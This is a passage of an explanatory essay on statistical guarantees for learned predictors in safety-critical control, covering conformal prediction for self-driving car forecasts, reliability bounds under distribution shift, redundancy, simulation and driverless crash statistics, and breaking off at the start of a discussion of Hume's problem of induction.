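# Statistical guarantees for learned predictors in safety-critical control, and their limits under distribution shift

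## What a statistical guarantee says

A statistical guarantee for a learned predictor is a proved bound on how often a model fitted to data errs when a controller acts on its output. Engineers want such bounds for the control of safety-critical systems, such as cars, aircraft, power grids and medical devices, whose failure can kill people or wreck property. The model may detect a pedestrian, estimate the state of a generator or forecast another vehicle's path. An algorithm derives the model's rule from recorded examples, so engineers lack the full specification they would check ordinary software against. Instead, they count the model's errors on examples not used in training and prove what that count implies for new cases.

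Every proof of this kind needs an assumption about how the new cases relate to the old ones. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, points out that learning theory covers only inputs from the same distribution as the training data, and that the error can be arbitrarily large if operation concentrates on conditions the data cover poorly. A difference between the training and operating distributions is called distribution shift, and it is the main reason a machine can be unsafe even when the theorem about it is correct.

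### A car that acts on forecasts

The software in an automated car repeats the same loop several times a second. Cameras and laser scanners locate nearby vehicles. A learned model uses their recent movements to forecast where each will be over the next few seconds, a planner chooses a path that keeps clear of them, and the actuators steer and brake. By then the traffic has moved, so the loop starts again. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes this sort of forecasting as critical for self-driving cars but difficult, because the motion of traffic depends on social conventions as well as physics.

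A forecast is a point on the road, and the other vehicle will almost never be at exactly that point. Some of the error comes from flaws in the model, and some would remain with any model because two drivers who approach a junction in the same way may turn in different directions. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) use the statistical term Bayes error for this second part in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*. Because of these errors, the planner needs a region to avoid, and the simplest is a disc around the forecast position.

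The car follows a design from *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022), with vehicles in place of the paper's pedestrians. The planner is a model predictive controller. At each step it computes a sequence of steering and acceleration commands for the seconds ahead, under the constraint that the car stay outside every disc by a safety margin. It carries out only the first command, then takes new measurements and recomputes the sequence. As long as the other vehicle is inside its disc and the car is outside it by the margin, the two cannot touch. The remaining task is to find a radius large enough that the vehicle lies inside the disc in, say, 99 cases out of 100.

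### Cases, distributions and the operational profile

A case is one encounter with another vehicle. The input is everything the model receives (recent tracks, the layout of the road), and the outcome is the vehicle's position three seconds later. A distribution assigns a probability to each combination of input and outcome. Sampling is independent if one draw carries no information about the next.

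Much of the theory needs only a weaker property, exchangeability, which means that the joint probability of a sequence of cases is the same in any order. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement. If an engineer shuffles 10,000 logged encounters and takes out 1,000, those 1,000 are exchangeable but not independent, because each draw changes what remains. Successive video frames of one drive are generally not exchangeable, because a braking car looks different when the frames are reversed. Lindemann and colleagues assume independence between whole trajectories, not between moments within a trajectory, so under this assumption a thousand frames of one encounter count as one case.

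Engineers divide their cases into separate training data to fit the model, calibration data to set an error bound or a safety radius, and test data to check the finished system. A model often fits its training cases more closely than new ones, so its errors on those cases tend to underestimate its errors on the road.

The quantity to bound is the failure probability, and it depends on use as well as on the model. Software engineers call the relative frequency of each input in operation the operational profile. Bensalem and colleagues define the error of a classifier with it:

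failure probability = sum over all inputs x of (probability of x in operation) × (1 if the model errs on x, otherwise 0)

With this weighting, the number equals the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems. It depends on where the model is used as well as on the model itself, so the car's forecasting model has one failure probability on a motorway route and another in a city centre.

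### The two numbers in "error at most ε with confidence 1 − δ"

Suppose an engineer has fixed the radius at two metres and tests it on 1,000 encounters. In five of them, the other vehicle ends up outside the disc. The observed miss rate is 0.5%, but the true rate may well be higher, because the sample may have been lucky. The usual way to allow for this is to state that the true rate is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ.

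Each number belongs to a different probability, as Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, set out. The ε bounds a probability over the next case. The model and the radius stay as they are, the world supplies a new encounter, and the chance of a miss is at most ε. The δ refers to the draw of the dataset. Imagine many teams that each collect their own data and apply the same recipe; at most a share δ of them will announce an ε that lies below the true error rate of their own system. For k misses among m test cases, the tightest ε solves

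Σ (j = 0 to k) C(m, j) εʲ (1 − ε)^(m−j) = δ

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of m. The left side is the probability of seeing k misses or fewer if the true rate were ε. The solution is therefore the rate at which so good a result would have had only probability δ, and any higher rate makes it less likely still. With m = 1,000, k = 5 and δ = 0.05, ε comes to about 0.0105. An observed rate of 0.5% thus supports a bound of a little over 1%. (Much smaller rates need much more data.)

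δ is the probability of drawing a dataset for which the bound is false, not the risk on a given trip. Once the data are collected, the bound is either true or false for this car, and this doesn't change from trip to trip.

Such a guarantee is also weaker than a proof that a certain failure never occurs, which engineers can sometimes give for conventional software. Bensalem and colleagues concede this but think such a proof is infeasible for learned components because their environment is so uncertain. They propose statements of the ε and δ form, over the distribution the component meets in operation, as the realistic target.

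This method leaves less data for training, because a case used to check the design cannot also help to train it. Paccagnan and colleagues compare several ways around this. Bounds based on the complexity of a whole class of models, such as those using the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, need no separate test set, but they are often so loose that they rule nothing out. Their own method, Pick-to-Learn, trains step by step on the cases where the current design does worst, and derives the bound from how few cases it has used when it stops. All of these techniques assume independent draws from one distribution, so the choice among them affects how tight the bound is and how much data is left for training, but not where the bound applies.

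### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The test-set method checks a radius already chosen, whereas conformal prediction finds the radius from the data. Vovk, Gammerman and their collaborators developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s on, and the version most common in practice, split conformal prediction, dates from 2002, according to the historical notes in the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024). The following steps adapt the textbook's treatment to the car.

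1. Fit the forecasting model on the training data, then freeze it.
2. Run it on n calibration encounters. For each one, compute a score: here, the distance in metres between the forecast position and the position where the vehicle really was.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
4. Choose a tolerated miss rate α. Multiply (n + 1) by (1 − α), round up to a whole number k, and take the k-th smallest score as the radius q.
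5. In operation, draw a disc of radius q around each forecast.

The claim is that the vehicle in a new encounter lies inside its disc with probability at least 1 − α. Statisticians call this probability coverage.

The proof ranks the new encounter's score, which is not yet known, with the n calibration scores from smallest to largest. If the n + 1 encounters are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, every ordering of the scores is equally likely, so the new score takes each rank from 1 to n + 1 with probability 1/(n + 1). The vehicle is inside the disc exactly when the new score is no larger than q, the k-th smallest calibration score. This happens exactly when fewer than k calibration scores lie below the new score, so that its rank is k or lower. The probability of this is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Ties cannot lower this probability.

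The n + 1 in step 4 ensures that the radius reaches the target coverage. With 100 calibration encounters and α = 0.1, the 90th smallest score covers 90% of the calibration cases, but the ranking argument gives it a coverage of only 90/101, or 89.1%, for a new encounter. The formula selects the 91st score instead and reaches 90.1%. When there are too few calibration encounters, k exceeds n and the method returns an infinite radius. For α = 0.01, this happens with fewer than 99 encounters.

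The argument does not depend on how the model works or how accurate it is. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the same proof for independent draws, and *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) likewise bases coverage on the exchangeability of the scores rather than the correctness of the model. A poor forecaster produces a large radius, which makes the car less useful before it makes anyone less safe. Lindemann and colleagues mention the "robot freezing problem", in which the regions to avoid grow so large that the planner finds no way forward.

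The guarantee depends on freezing the model in step 1. Suppose an engineer compares the errors of two forecasting models on the calibration encounters, keeps the better model, and then uses the same encounters to set its radius. This procedure loses the guarantee, and Angelopoulos and colleagues leave the explanation as an exercise. The chosen model's low error may be partly due to chance in that calibration set, so its scores there are no longer exchangeable with its score on a new encounter. Using a fresh calibration set to set the radius restores the guarantee.

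### A worked case with 999 calibration encounters

For n = 999 and α = 0.01, (n + 1)(1 − α) = 990, so the radius is the 990th smallest calibration score, and nine scores lie above it. If no scores tie, the general theorem bounds the coverage between 0.990 and 0.991, and the coverage is exactly 0.990 because (n + 1)(1 − α) is an integer.

This figure is an average over the new encounter and the calibration set. The car's operator has only one calibration set, which fixes both the radius and the share of future encounters inside the disc. That share is unknown and may be, for example, 0.993 or 0.986.

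The coverage of the disc is the percentile, in the true distribution of scores, of the score that set the radius. If the encounters are independent draws from one distribution, their scores' percentiles are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, so the coverage behaves like the 990th smallest of 999 independent uniform draws. It therefore follows a Beta(990, 10) distribution, with a mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of about 0.003.

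A spread of 0.003 is 30% of the 0.01 miss rate that the operator meant to tolerate. About 46% of calibration sets lead to a true coverage below 99%, and about 7% lead to a coverage below 98.5%, which means more than one and a half times the intended number of misses. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) calls such a substantial shortfall a bad calibration. It notes that the ordinary conformal guarantee controls only the mean of the distribution of true coverage, while the lower tail determines how often a bad calibration occurs.

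An operator can guard against an unlucky calibration set by using a larger disc. If the radius is the 995th score instead of the 990th, the chance that true coverage is below 99% falls to about 3%. This guarantee again has an ε (0.01) and a δ (about 0.03), and it comes from the same binomial equation as the test-set method, with the misses counted differently. If the operator keeps the 990th score, the guarantee at 95% confidence is a miss rate of at most about 1.6%. One can also fix ε and δ first and solve for the number of calibration cases, as *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) does for sets of states that a controlled system may reach.

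Exchangeability is enough to guarantee average coverage, but this second kind of statement, about the operator's own calibration set, requires independence. The distribution of the calibration scores has to approach the true distribution as the number of scores grows, and Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that this need not happen when the data are merely exchangeable.

### From one forecast to a whole drive

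The guarantee so far covers one forecast at one moment, but a drive needs many discs to hold in succession. Lindemann and colleagues use Boole's inequality, which bounds the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong by the sum of their separate probabilities. To keep the chance of any miss over 30 time steps below 5%, they allow each step a miss rate of 0.05/30, or about 0.17%. With their 1,500 calibration trajectories, the radius then depends on the 1,499th smallest score, which is the second-largest error in the set.

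They tested the planner in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a car that crosses an intersection among four pedestrians. The car broke the safety constraint in one of 100 runs. They take this as confirmation of their theorem, which allows at most five violations in 100 on average. A more cautious reading uses the binomial equation, which gives a violation rate of at most 4.7% at 95% confidence, just under the theorem's 5% limit. The tested planner also differed from the one in the theorem in two ways. For each look-ahead time, it used the smallest radius that the calibration had produced at any moment of the drive. And because its equations did not match the simulated car exactly, it was allowed to relax the constraint when it could find no admissible path. The 100 runs are therefore decent evidence that the approach works in that simulator, but weaker evidence for the theorem.

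In a simpler simulation with three pedestrians, the discs contained the pedestrians throughout 498 of 500 test trajectories, while the guarantee was 95%. Boole's inequality is conservative because it adds the error probabilities for each moment separately, even though errors at neighbouring moments tend to occur together. Lindemann and colleagues name this as a likely source of needlessly large regions. In both simulations, the same program with the same settings generated the calibration and test trajectories, so the assumption of a single distribution held by construction, which nobody can arrange on a real road.

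### Average coverage and coverage in each situation

Coverage of 99% is an average over all encounters in the operational profile, so coverage can be much lower in some kinds of encounter. Suppose one encounter in a hundred takes place at roadworks, where vehicles swerve and stop in ways the model forecasts badly. The following figures are compatible with a valid 99% guarantee.

| Road type | Encounters | Vehicle outside the disc | Coverage |
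|---|---|---|---|
| Roadworks | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| All other roads | 9,900 | 50 | 99.5% |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 99% |

At roadworks the disc fails about half the time. This would be hard to notice in the calibration data, because only about ten of the 999 calibration encounters come from roadworks. About five of those would be among the nine scores above the radius, and nobody would have a reason to examine them unless the log included the road type. The guarantee also depends on the profile. On a route where roadworks make up a fifth of all encounters, the same car with the same radius has a coverage of about 90%, with ten times as many misses as before, even though the model and the traffic at roadworks have not changed.

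The obvious remedy is a separate radius for each road type. The ranking argument applies within each type as it did overall, provided that the car can identify the type of road it is on. But a finite radius at α = 0.01 requires 99 encounters of each type, and the data contain only ten at roadworks. To collect 99 at the natural rate, the operator would have to log almost 10,000 encounters in total, or else seek out roadworks deliberately. Dividing the data further by weather, time of day or vehicle type multiplies the number of encounters needed.

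A better score can narrow the gap without dividing the data. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the scaled residual, which divides each error by an estimate of the typical error size for similar inputs. The disc then grows at roadworks and shrinks on an empty motorway. Average coverage is still guaranteed, but how much coverage improves at roadworks depends on the quality of the estimate, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

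When inputs vary continuously, as positions and speeds do, no useful method can guarantee 99% coverage at every single input without further assumptions. A finite dataset almost never contains the same input twice, so traffic could behave very differently at one particular combination of speeds and positions, and in a tiny neighbourhood around it, without the data showing it. A method that guarantees coverage there under every conceivable distribution has to allow for any outcome, so its regions must have infinite size on average. A trivial method meets the requirement by ignoring the input and declaring the whole plane off limits 99% of the time and nothing off limits otherwise. This covers the vehicle with probability 99% at every input, but a planner could not use it to drive.

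Coverage is therefore attainable within a few large groups, but coverage at each point requires an assumption about how smoothly traffic behaviour varies from one input to the next. The engineer chooses the groups, and any group left out has no guarantee of its own.

### The assumptions behind the car's guarantee

The claim that the car keeps clear of other vehicles in at least 99% of encounters rests on the following assumptions.

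- The encounters in operation come from the same distribution as the calibration encounters, with the same operational profile. (Some conformal methods tolerate a limited departure from this.)
- The calibration encounters and the new one are exchangeable. For any statement about one particular calibration set, they are independent draws.
- The engineers fixed the model, the score and α without looking at the calibration data.
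- There are enough calibration encounters for the miss rate in question.
- The sensors report correctly where the other vehicles are, both in the calibration records and on the road.
- The car's own movements do not change how the other vehicles behave.
- The planner always finds a path outside the discs, and the car follows it as the planner's equations predict.
- For a drive of many steps, the radius allows for all of them together.
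- An average over all encounters is an acceptable measure of safety, even if the misses cluster in a few situations.

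## How small a failure rate data can support

The number of recorded cases limits how low a failure rate an engineer can claim, even when every assumption behind the car's guarantee holds. Those assumptions are that the encounters are independent, the traffic does not change, and the sensors measure correctly. The usual targets for fatal failures are far below the lowest rate the data can support.

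### The zero-failure bound

The best result a test can have is no failures at all. If the true failure probability is p, the chance that n independent cases all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes, so the engineer looks for the value at which this chance falls to δ:

(1 − p)ⁿ = δ

This is the binomial equation for the test-set method with k = 0. Since 1 − p is never larger than e^(−p), its solution satisfies

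p ≤ ln(1/δ)/n

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is 2.996, so the upper limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no failures, the limit is 0.3% after a thousand cases and three in a million after a million cases. With one failure among the n cases, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and with two it rises to about 6.3/n.

For a machine that runs continuously, the data are measured in hours of operation instead of cases. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of t hours without one is e^(−λt), so observing t failure-free hours gives the bound λ ≤ ln(1/δ)/t.

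The best-known target, from civil aviation, is fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that the rule excluded software faults, and they object to exempting software wherever engineers quantify the other risks. They also defend the target because, in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just meets it has about a 0.1 probability of failing catastrophically at least once, and each aircraft carries many such systems.

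To support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour at 95% confidence, a system has to run for about 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure. That would take about 340,000 years with one copy, or 340 years with a thousand identical copies running in parallel. If engineers retrain the model or change the software during that time, the hours logged before the change are evidence about a different system.

Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, quotes George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies study of the subject, as saying that people in machine learning may be happy with 95% or 97% performance, while safety-critical systems call for errors of 10⁻⁹. The unit of such a target matters. A controller makes many decisions in an hour, so an hourly target becomes a much smaller number per decision. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of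 Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), take a flight controller that processes ten inputs a second and is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, which leaves 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ for each input.

Split conformal prediction runs into the same limit. Its radius is finite only if (n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, which rearranges to

n ≥ 1/α − 1

For α = 10⁻⁸, the engineer needs 99,999,999 calibration cases, and the radius is then the largest error among them. The guarantee still holds only on average over calibration sets. When the largest error sets the radius, the chance that the true miss rate exceeds p is (1 − p)ⁿ, the same expression as for a test with no failures. About 37% of calibration sets of this size therefore give a miss rate above 10⁻⁸, and claiming a miss rate of at most 10⁻⁸ with 95% confidence takes about 300 million cases.

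### Forecasts of human drivers at very low error rates

Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, examined how far the forecasting models of the time fell short of such rates. The planners they surveyed had guarantees that allowed a violation probability δ of 0.001 or more over each planning horizon. If a horizon lasts ten seconds, a risk of 0.001 means an average of one violation in a little under three hours of driving. They used US crash statistics to estimate that human drivers' risk is below 10⁻⁷ per horizon, and they set a target of 10⁻⁸ for machines. That target allows one violation in about 278,000 hours, still some 3,600 times the airliner rate.

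The data were ten-second trajectories cut from highD, a collection of vehicle tracks recorded by drones above German motorways. A model receives the first two seconds of a car's trajectory, along with the positions and speeds of the surrounding cars, and outputs a region designed so that the car leaves it with probability δ during the remaining eight seconds.

Cheng and colleagues made this task as easy as they could. To exclude distribution shift, they trained only on trajectories in similar traffic that stayed within two feet of some test trajectory for the first two seconds. They assumed an oracle that supplied each car's target lane, which no real forecaster has. They counted a miss only if it occurred within two seconds, because a planner would recompute its path by then. For each δ, they divided the observed number of misses by the number the model predicted, so a perfect model would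 have a ratio of 1.

The Gaussian model, which assumes bell-shaped errors, was adequate for δ of 0.01 and above and badly wrong below that. Mixtures of two to four Gaussians did no better at low δ. The noisy-rational model assumes that drivers choose roughly optimal actions, with worse actions exponentially less likely. In this setting it reduces to a Gaussian, so it has the same errors. Quantile regression makes no assumption about the shape of the errors and fits the smallest tube containing a share 1 − δ of the training trajectories. It did better than the Gaussian for δ above 0.1 but deteriorated quickly below that, because hardly any data lie outside the tube. The models' predicted probabilities of rare events were often wrong by several orders of magnitude.

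A Gaussian region for very low δ would also be hard to use. Because drivers occasionally swerve, at five standard deviations, or a δ of about 10⁻⁷, the region around a car spread into the neighbouring lanes, and nobody could overtake the car without entering the region.

Quantile regression improves slowly with more data. Cheng and colleagues measured the smallest δ at which the tube was still roughly accurate and found that it shrank in proportion to the amount of training data. Extrapolating to δ = 10⁻⁸, they estimated that trillions of kilometres of driving data would be needed. For comparison, all the cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018. They also tried scenario optimisation, which draws a region around all the observed trajectories and derives δ from their number. With 40,000 trajectories, it reached a δ of about 10⁻⁴. Generative models, which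 produce sample trajectories instead of a region, would need at least 10⁸ samples per forecast for δ = 10⁻⁸, which would take almost two months at 0.05 seconds per sample.

The experiment is good evidence that a Gaussian fits human driving poorly. It is weaker evidence about violation ratios near 10⁻⁸, because highD contains far fewer than 10⁸ trajectories, too few to observe a ratio that low. The figure of trillions of kilometres is an extrapolation over many orders of magnitude. It is also far more than conformal prediction needs, since 100 million ten-second cases at 100 km/h come to only 28 million kilometres. Most of the difference probably arises because a conformal radius need only hold on average over all traffic, whereas Cheng and colleagues fitted regions to particular situations, each with a small share of the data. A car can also leave its region without hitting anything, so a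 safe system may not need regions with a violation ratio as low as 10⁻⁸.

Forecasting models have improved since 2021, and one with a more flexible output can avoid the error that comes from assuming a Gaussian shape. It still has to learn how often rare manoeuvres occur from the few examples in its data. The conformal planner of Lindemann and colleagues, published a year later, needs no assumption about shape, but its guarantee was only 95% per run. Other later work uses simulation to estimate rare failures.

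### Testing and prior belief

The problem is older than learned predictors. Butler and Finelli considered conventional flight software with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours, or about one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. Testing one copy would take over a million years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at the same time would take 114 years. Their argument applies equally to a neural network because they treated the software as a black box, tested only by checking its outputs.

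One reply was that engineers learn from each failure they repair, and that they can predict the final version's reliability from the trend of improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this idea to published data on six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as testers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. Estimates for the other programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because testing tends to reveal the faults that cause frequent failures early, leaving those that rarely cause one.

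Littlewood and Strigini prefer to put the question in Bayesian terms, where the engineer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. For an engineer who begins with no information, the probability of surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

Without strong prior belief about the failure rate, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a one-half chance of surviving another 1,000. An engineer who wants even odds of surviving 10⁹ hours first has to observe 10⁹ hours without failure. Only very strong prior belief can replace some of this testing. For example, an engineer who wants a median time to failure of 10⁶ hours but can test for only 1,000 has to believe before testing that the median is 10⁶ hours.

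They then ask where such a belief could come from. A good record on earlier projects helps little, because an observer who starts out ignorant and sees ten successes in ten projects would give the next one a probability of success of only 11/12. A mathematical proof of correctness applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, which may differ from the real product and environment. Combining several kinds of evidence raises confidence, but not enough to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

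Conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers at City, University of London later developed, is the most careful attempt to use prior evidence. The engineer doesn't have to specify a complete prior distribution. Instead, the engineer states one belief that the evidence can justify, such as a probability θ that the software contains no dangerous fault, and assumes the worst about everything else. If there is a fault, a high failure rate would almost certainly have shown up during t hours of testing, and a very low rate would do little harm. The worst case lies between them, at about one failure in t hours. The probability of failure in the next hour is then at most about

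(1 − θ)/(θ × e × t), where e ≈ 2.718

With θ = 0.9, a probability of 10⁻⁹ requires about 41 million failure-free hours, compared with 10⁹ for an engineer who starts with no information. With θ = 0.999, it requires about 370,000 hours, or 42 years of continuous operation, which a modest fleet could accumulate.

This helps with a small conventional program that may well be free of faults. A learned forecaster will always make some errors, because no model can remove all uncertainty about other drivers. The engineer would need good reason to believe that its dangerous errors are extremely rare, which is more or less what the test was supposed to establish. The method is more promising for simple safeguards around the forecaster.

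### Redundancy

Aircraft designers reach very low failure rates in hardware by combining several less reliable components. Butler and Finelli show the calculation for three programs that vote on each output. The system fails when at least two of them fail on the same input. If each program fails with probability p and the failures are independent, the system fails with a probability of about 3p² per execution. Testers can measure a p of 10⁻⁶ fairly quickly, and at one execution per second the system then fails with a probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour.

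Without independence, the same three programs could have a failure probability anywhere from 0 to about 10⁻² per hour, and testing cannot exclude the bad cases. Suppose a single program fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. Independence would imply joint failures at about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true rate of joint failures were 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred years of testing would most likely still show none.

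Separate power supplies and housings make it plausible that physical faults in hardware occur independently. Programs are different. In an experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs each and found many more joint failures than there would be if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini give a reason that holds even if the programming teams never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure suggests that the input is hard and that other versions are more likely to fail on it too.

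This effect can be large. Suppose two forecasters each have the 1% average miss rate of the roadworks example, and their misses are independent on any given type of road. At roadworks, each misses half of the encounters, so both miss a quarter. These joint misses alone amount to 25 in every 10,000 encounters overall, whereas multiplying the two average miss rates gives only 1 in 10,000.

Cheng and colleagues accept that no single module has to reach a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ if independent modules back it up. They consider it reasonable to assume that different sensors make errors independently, but not that forecasts of human behaviour do. If a driver signals left and turns right, every forecaster that relies on the signal will be wrong. They propose building rules of interaction into the system, for example that a driver who yields to a merging car will not then speed up and hit it. The resulting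 guarantee depends on drivers obeying these rules.

Redundancy needs a weaker kind of independence when a complex channel, which sometimes fails, is paired with one so simple that it may contain no fault at all. Whether the simple channel contains a fault does not depend on the input, so a fault is no more likely to be present on hard inputs than on easy ones. The probability that both channels fail is therefore at most the probability that the complex one fails multiplied by the probability that the simple one contains a fault. If these are 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, the bound is 10⁻⁹. An emergency brake triggered by radar might serve as the simple channel for a learned planner, provided that "no fault" covers the radar and the stopping distance as well as the code. An engineer also needs separate grounds for the two probabilities, because misunderstanding a single requirement could make both too optimistic.

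### Simulation and extrapolation

A simulator can run many more hours than a fleet, but ordinary simulation wastes nearly all of them on uneventful driving. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, describes the standard remedy, importance sampling. The engineer fits a probability model P to normal operation, then simulates from another distribution Q that makes dangerous situations much more common. Each failure counts with a weight that corrects for the change:

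estimated failure probability = (1/N) × sum over the failing runs of P(s)/Q(s)

Here N is the number of runs and s is the simulated situation. Suppose the system fails when a normally distributed error exceeds its mean by more than five standard deviations. The probability of failure is then 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, so ordinary simulation produces about one failure per 3.5 million runs. If Q shifts the mean to the failure threshold, half of the runs fail, and 5,000 runs are enough to estimate the probability to within a few per cent.

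The estimate is accurate only if P is. If the errors actually follow a Laplace distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, its heavier tails make the true probability about 4.2 × 10⁻⁴, nearly 1,500 times the estimate. The probabilities of exceeding two standard deviations are much closer (2.3% under P and 3.0% under the Laplace distribution), so a small dataset might not distinguish the two. Cheng and colleagues found this kind of mismatch when they fitted models to human driving. The simulator must also reproduce how the sensors and the car behave, and sampling from Q must produce every important kind of failure, because a failure that never occurs in simulation adds nothing to the estimate.

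Dietterich's example is a runway detector that Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues tested in 2024. They used a fast approximate model of the detector to search for regions where it fails. About 57% of their samples fell in such regions, compared with 0.6% in ordinary random sampling, and they estimated a failure probability of 5.8 × 10⁻³. The method greatly reduces computation, but this test doesn't show how accurate it is at a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, where no one could check the result by ordinary sampling.

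Extreme-value theory extrapolates from the largest errors in the data. For a wide class of distributions, the amount y by which an error exceeds a high threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(excess > y) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The parameter σ sets the scale, and ξ determines how heavy the tail is. Suppose an engineer has 100,000 independent encounters and fits the curve to the largest 100 errors, which lie above the one-in-a-thousand threshold. If the best estimate of ξ is 0, its 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.2. The error size exceeded with probability 10⁻⁸ is 11.5σ above the threshold if ξ = 0, 4.5σ if ξ = −0.2, and 45σ if ξ = 0.2. This tenfold range is too wide to set a safety margin for a car that has to fit between other cars. The theory also assumes that the most extreme errors continue the pattern of the moderately large ones. If the data contain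 lane drifts but no wrong-way drivers, the fitted curve gives no information about wrong-way drivers.

### What driverless mileage supports

Kalra and Paddock, in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the zero-failure bound to road deaths, using a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet's death rate is no higher, its operator needs about 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million, miles without a death. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to drive that far.

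Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has now covered almost this distance. On 24 September 2026, it announced an analysis of its own record up to the end of June, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company takes its crash data from the reports it must file with the federal road safety agency and compares its crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. Its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and outsiders can download the data to repeat the analysis.

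| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | 95% interval | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 | 0.58–0.78 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 0.23–0.37 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.002–0.03 | 0.21 |

The counts are derived from Waymo's published mileage and percentage reductions, and the intervals use the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses. The counts include all crashes, regardless of who was at fault. The reduction in injury crashes was largest for collisions at intersections (15, against about 404 expected for human drivers) and single-vehicle crashes (2 against 72). There were 7 crashes with injured pedestrians, against an expected 93. Front-to-rear collisions showed the smallest reduction (88 against 169) and make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

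For injuries and airbag deployments, the gap is much too large to be due to chance. Even for serious injuries, with only three crashes, the upper end of the interval is well below the human rate. The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's counts but not for errors in the comparison. Waymo corrects the human injury rate for crashes that nobody reported to the police, using a national estimate that may not fit each city. It adjusts for where in a city its cars drive but not for the time of day, and it leaves out freeways. Quartz (2026) reported that analysts had a related concern about an earlier release of the data, because the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

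The evidence is weaker for any single city or software release. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, which it lists as a 100% reduction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22 there. Human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of driving the same distance without such a crash. The totals also combine many software releases, so they describe the average across those releases, not the current one. A release that has driven 10 million miles without a death supports an upper limit of 30 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly 28 times Kalra and Paddock's benchmark.

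Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, gives no separate rate for them, and acknowledges that it has not driven enough for a statistically significant comparison. If none of its crashes had been fatal, the upper limit on the rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, about equal to the US rate. A single fatal crash would raise the limit to 1.75. Waymo also cites a study that reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Waymo's software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such a study measures how well the software avoids the fatal crashes of human drivers, but not how often it might cause new kinds of crash.

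At an assumed average speed of 20 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles of driving takes about 13.6 million hours. If a type of failure never occurred in that time, the zero-failure bound on its rate is about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, roughly 200 times the maximum rate allowed in aviation.

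## The problem of induction behind every guarantee

The zero-failure bound and conformal prediction both assume that new cases arise in the same way as the recorded ones. Without that assumption, a fleet's past mileage sets no limit on its future crash rate. Inference from observed to unobserved cases is called induction, and philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether it can be justified.

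### Hume's argument

David Hume set out the problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and again, more briefly, in 1748. In one of his examples, people expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them because similar-looking bread always has. Hume accepts that everyone reasons this way and asks what the reasoning is based on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his argument in eight premises, roughly as follows.

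1. All arguments are either demonstrative, which means that they need no experience, or probable, which means that they draw on it.
2. The inference to the next loaf presupposes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones (the uniformity principle).
3. A demonstrative argument establishes only claims whose denial is a contradiction.
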